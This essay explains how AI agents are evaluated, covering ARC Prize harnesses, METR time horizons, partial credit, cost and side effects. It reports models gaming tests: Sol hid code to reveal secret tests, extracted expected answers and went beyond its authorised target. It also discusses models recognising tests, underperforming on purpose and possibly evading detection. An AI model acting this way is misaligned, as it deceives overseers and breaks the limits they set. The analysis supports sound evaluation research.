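Astra also wrote compact notes on each game's rules, the positions of objects and the moves it planned. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs to simulate the games. One, for a maze with moving guards, compared its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that Astra's success depended partly on prediction, although ARC Prize scored only the moves.

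ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, while the real world often has neither. Comparing harnesses also can't show whether a developer trained its model on similar games. ARC Prize worries about such training and tries to discount it in its official rankings, but someone would need access to the training data to rule it out.

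### Is it the model or the whole system?

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that turns a history into an action. The agent is therefore the model together with its harness, and each of Astra's scores is a legitimate measurement of an agent. Anyone deciding whether to use a system, or how dangerous it might be, should also care about the combination, since the combination is what will act.

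Comparing models is harder because a common harness may suit some better than others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness removes. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who kept their memories between moves when they took the test. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It believes that a future general intelligence should also succeed with the Standard harness, which measures how well a model decides what to write down.

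A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on others. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result shows that the model could see the grid and submit moves well enough to win. But the harness supplied a strategy that worked in only some games, and Chollet would count that strategy as prior knowledge.

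On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% for a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools, and 95.3% for one to which ARC Prize added as much human knowledge as it could. The software company Agno reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on these games without notes and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. These are a vendor's own results, but they illustrate how much a few pages of notes can change a score. A tester measuring learning has to delete such notes between trials or count them as experience.

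Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism applies more to the Duke harness than to the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize describes the adapter as preserving reasoning and condensing history, neither of which gives the model instructions on how to play.

Many rankings now score a model and its tools as a pair. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 59 on its index of coding agents with Google's Antigravity tool. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 with Anthropic's Claude Code. These scores help someone choose between the two products, but the three-point gap could come from the models, the tools or how well each pair works together. A tester could learn more by trying each model with both tools.

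### METR's time horizon

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, using mainly software tasks. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, based on timed attempts or an estimate, not the time the model takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are more than 100 tasks, which range from a few minutes to an entire day.

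Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to the results and finds the length at which it predicts success half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

odds of success = (*H*/*t*)^β,

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/β). Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons, as in this invented example.

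| Length of task for a person | Success of system A (β = 1) | Success of system B (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% |

A and B both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, but A's 80% horizon is 2 hours and B's is 4 hours. B is the better choice for routine work that takes a few hours. A is better for a very long task if someone can easily check the result and try again. Neither is reliable enough to do an eight-hour task unsupervised.

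The estimates are also uncertain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of this range is more than four times the bottom, so a modest difference between two models' estimates may mean very little.

A sample of software tasks covers only a small part of Legg and Hutter's range of environments. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine, since a task can take a person hours just because it involves a lot of typing. And a long horizon in software doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated horizon of at least 11 hours on METR's tasks but scored 7.8% on games that people typically solved in about eight minutes. The scoring methods differ, and the Standard harness lowered Sol's score on the games. But even with its reasoning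 preserved, Sol scored lower on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### What counts as success

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different horizons because the model often cheated. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code to reveal the secret tests for its program. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

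| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the attempts with cheating are left out. Each treatment produces a different curve, which explains the spread, and the effect is especially large when the treatment changes the results of the few longest tasks.

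When METR left out the attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, although the tasks take people a day at most. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believed that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, but says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

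The horizons differ because they measure success at different goals. Stealing the answer is a success, sometimes a very skilful one, if the goal is to get the automatic scorer to accept an answer, but a failure if the goal is to write a working program. In Legg and Hutter's framework, a bug that rewards a stolen answer is part of the environment. To calculate Sol's optimisation power, a tester would have to know whether Sol preferred an accepted answer or a working program.

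METR thinks that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers who word them differently could therefore get different horizons from the same tasks. The best remedy is probably to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, because none of the three treatments shows what Sol would have done if it couldn't cheat. Until then, separate rates of proper solutions, cheating and failure are more informative than a single horizon.

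### Full completion and partial credit

Even when agents don't cheat, a tester has to decide how to score work that is nearly right. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long desktop jobs that require carrying information between programs and producing a finished result. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines two scores for these jobs. Binary accuracy counts a job only if it earns full marks, while partial accuracy is the average mark across all jobs.

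Partial accuracy and binary accuracy can rank systems in opposite orders. A system that does 40% of jobs perfectly and gets nothing right in the others scores 40% on both. A system that gets 90% of every job right scores 90% on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy. The second system might be more useful to someone who checks all its work, while the first would save more time if its failures were obvious.

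Progress also looks different on the two scores. In a job with 20 requirements, an agent that meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99%, it completes the job 82% of the time. The partial score rises by 4 points and the binary score by 46. The partial score gives more information about weak systems, which rarely finish a whole job, while the binary score is closer to the share of jobs an employer would get completed.

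Partial credit can also reward a result that is worse than doing nothing. If an agent has to move money between two accounts, it might withdraw the money from one and fail to deposit it in the other. A scorer that checks each account separately would give it half marks. The right score depends on the goal, so the designer has to decide for each job whether a half-finished result is worth anything.

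*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that OSWorld 2.0 also includes an analysis of why agents fail, for example because they lose track of a constraint or don't verify their work. Scores can also depend on the harness. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets an agent type commands as well as click, while most of the main official baselines can only use the screen, so a higher score might come from that extra tool. The project's simulated user, which answers the agent's questions, ran on the same model as the agent, so the two may share misunderstandings that a real user might correct.

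### Cost and reliability

Neither Legg and Hutter's measure nor Chollet's main formula includes the price of computing, but anyone choosing a system has to consider it. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run in which Astra scored 99.9%, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. It paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but cost far more per game. On the Standard harness, Astra cost even more and scored lower, because it used a lot of computing to repeat reasoning it had already done.

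Money isn't a stable measure of resources. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Argon model and GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 on its general index. Argon cost $1.99 a task and Astra $3.26, but Argon was cheaper only because Google was offering a 50% discount. At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98, and it generated more than twice as much text per task than Astra did. Testers should report the amount of computing or text along with the price, although a word from one model may take more computing than a word from another.

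Measuring reliability requires running each task more than once. If a system scores 50% when each task is run once, it could be a system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or one that has an even chance on every task each time. In the first case, trying again wouldn't help, but a user could learn which tasks to avoid. In the second, the system would solve a task within three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, provided someone could recognise a correct result.

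### Side effects

A score based on the final result can miss damage done along the way. An agent might produce a perfect report but delete someone else's files to make room for it. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the deletion lowers the agent's score only if it lowers the reward, so the designer has to anticipate side effects and account for them in the reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

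This is a large improvement on that test, but a score of zero doesn't prove the behaviour is impossible. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3%. The developer also designed the test after a known incident, so the model might still cause harm in ways the test didn't cover. The result may not apply to later versions either. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

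### When a model recognises the test

All these tests rely on a system behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, the tester may be measuring behavior that occurs only in tests.

A model's score could be too favourable if it behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, or too low if it does badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

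In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads that report as showing much more awareness of tests than before, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. He quotes Argon's reasoning that hijacking a compiler would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, so it must not do it. The model made the right choice, but its reasoning apparently depended on researchers reading about it, which gives little assurance about what it would do if it expected nobody to find out.

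Testers can make their tasks more realistic, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. Google has some evidence from ordinary use for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October 2026. According to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026), alerts about serious misbehaviour fell by almost 80% when the model worked alongside Google's own developers. This figure is more relevant to everyday behaviour than a staged test, but it includes only the misbehaviour that Google's monitoring detected.

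METR raised this problem in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing before release can't settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
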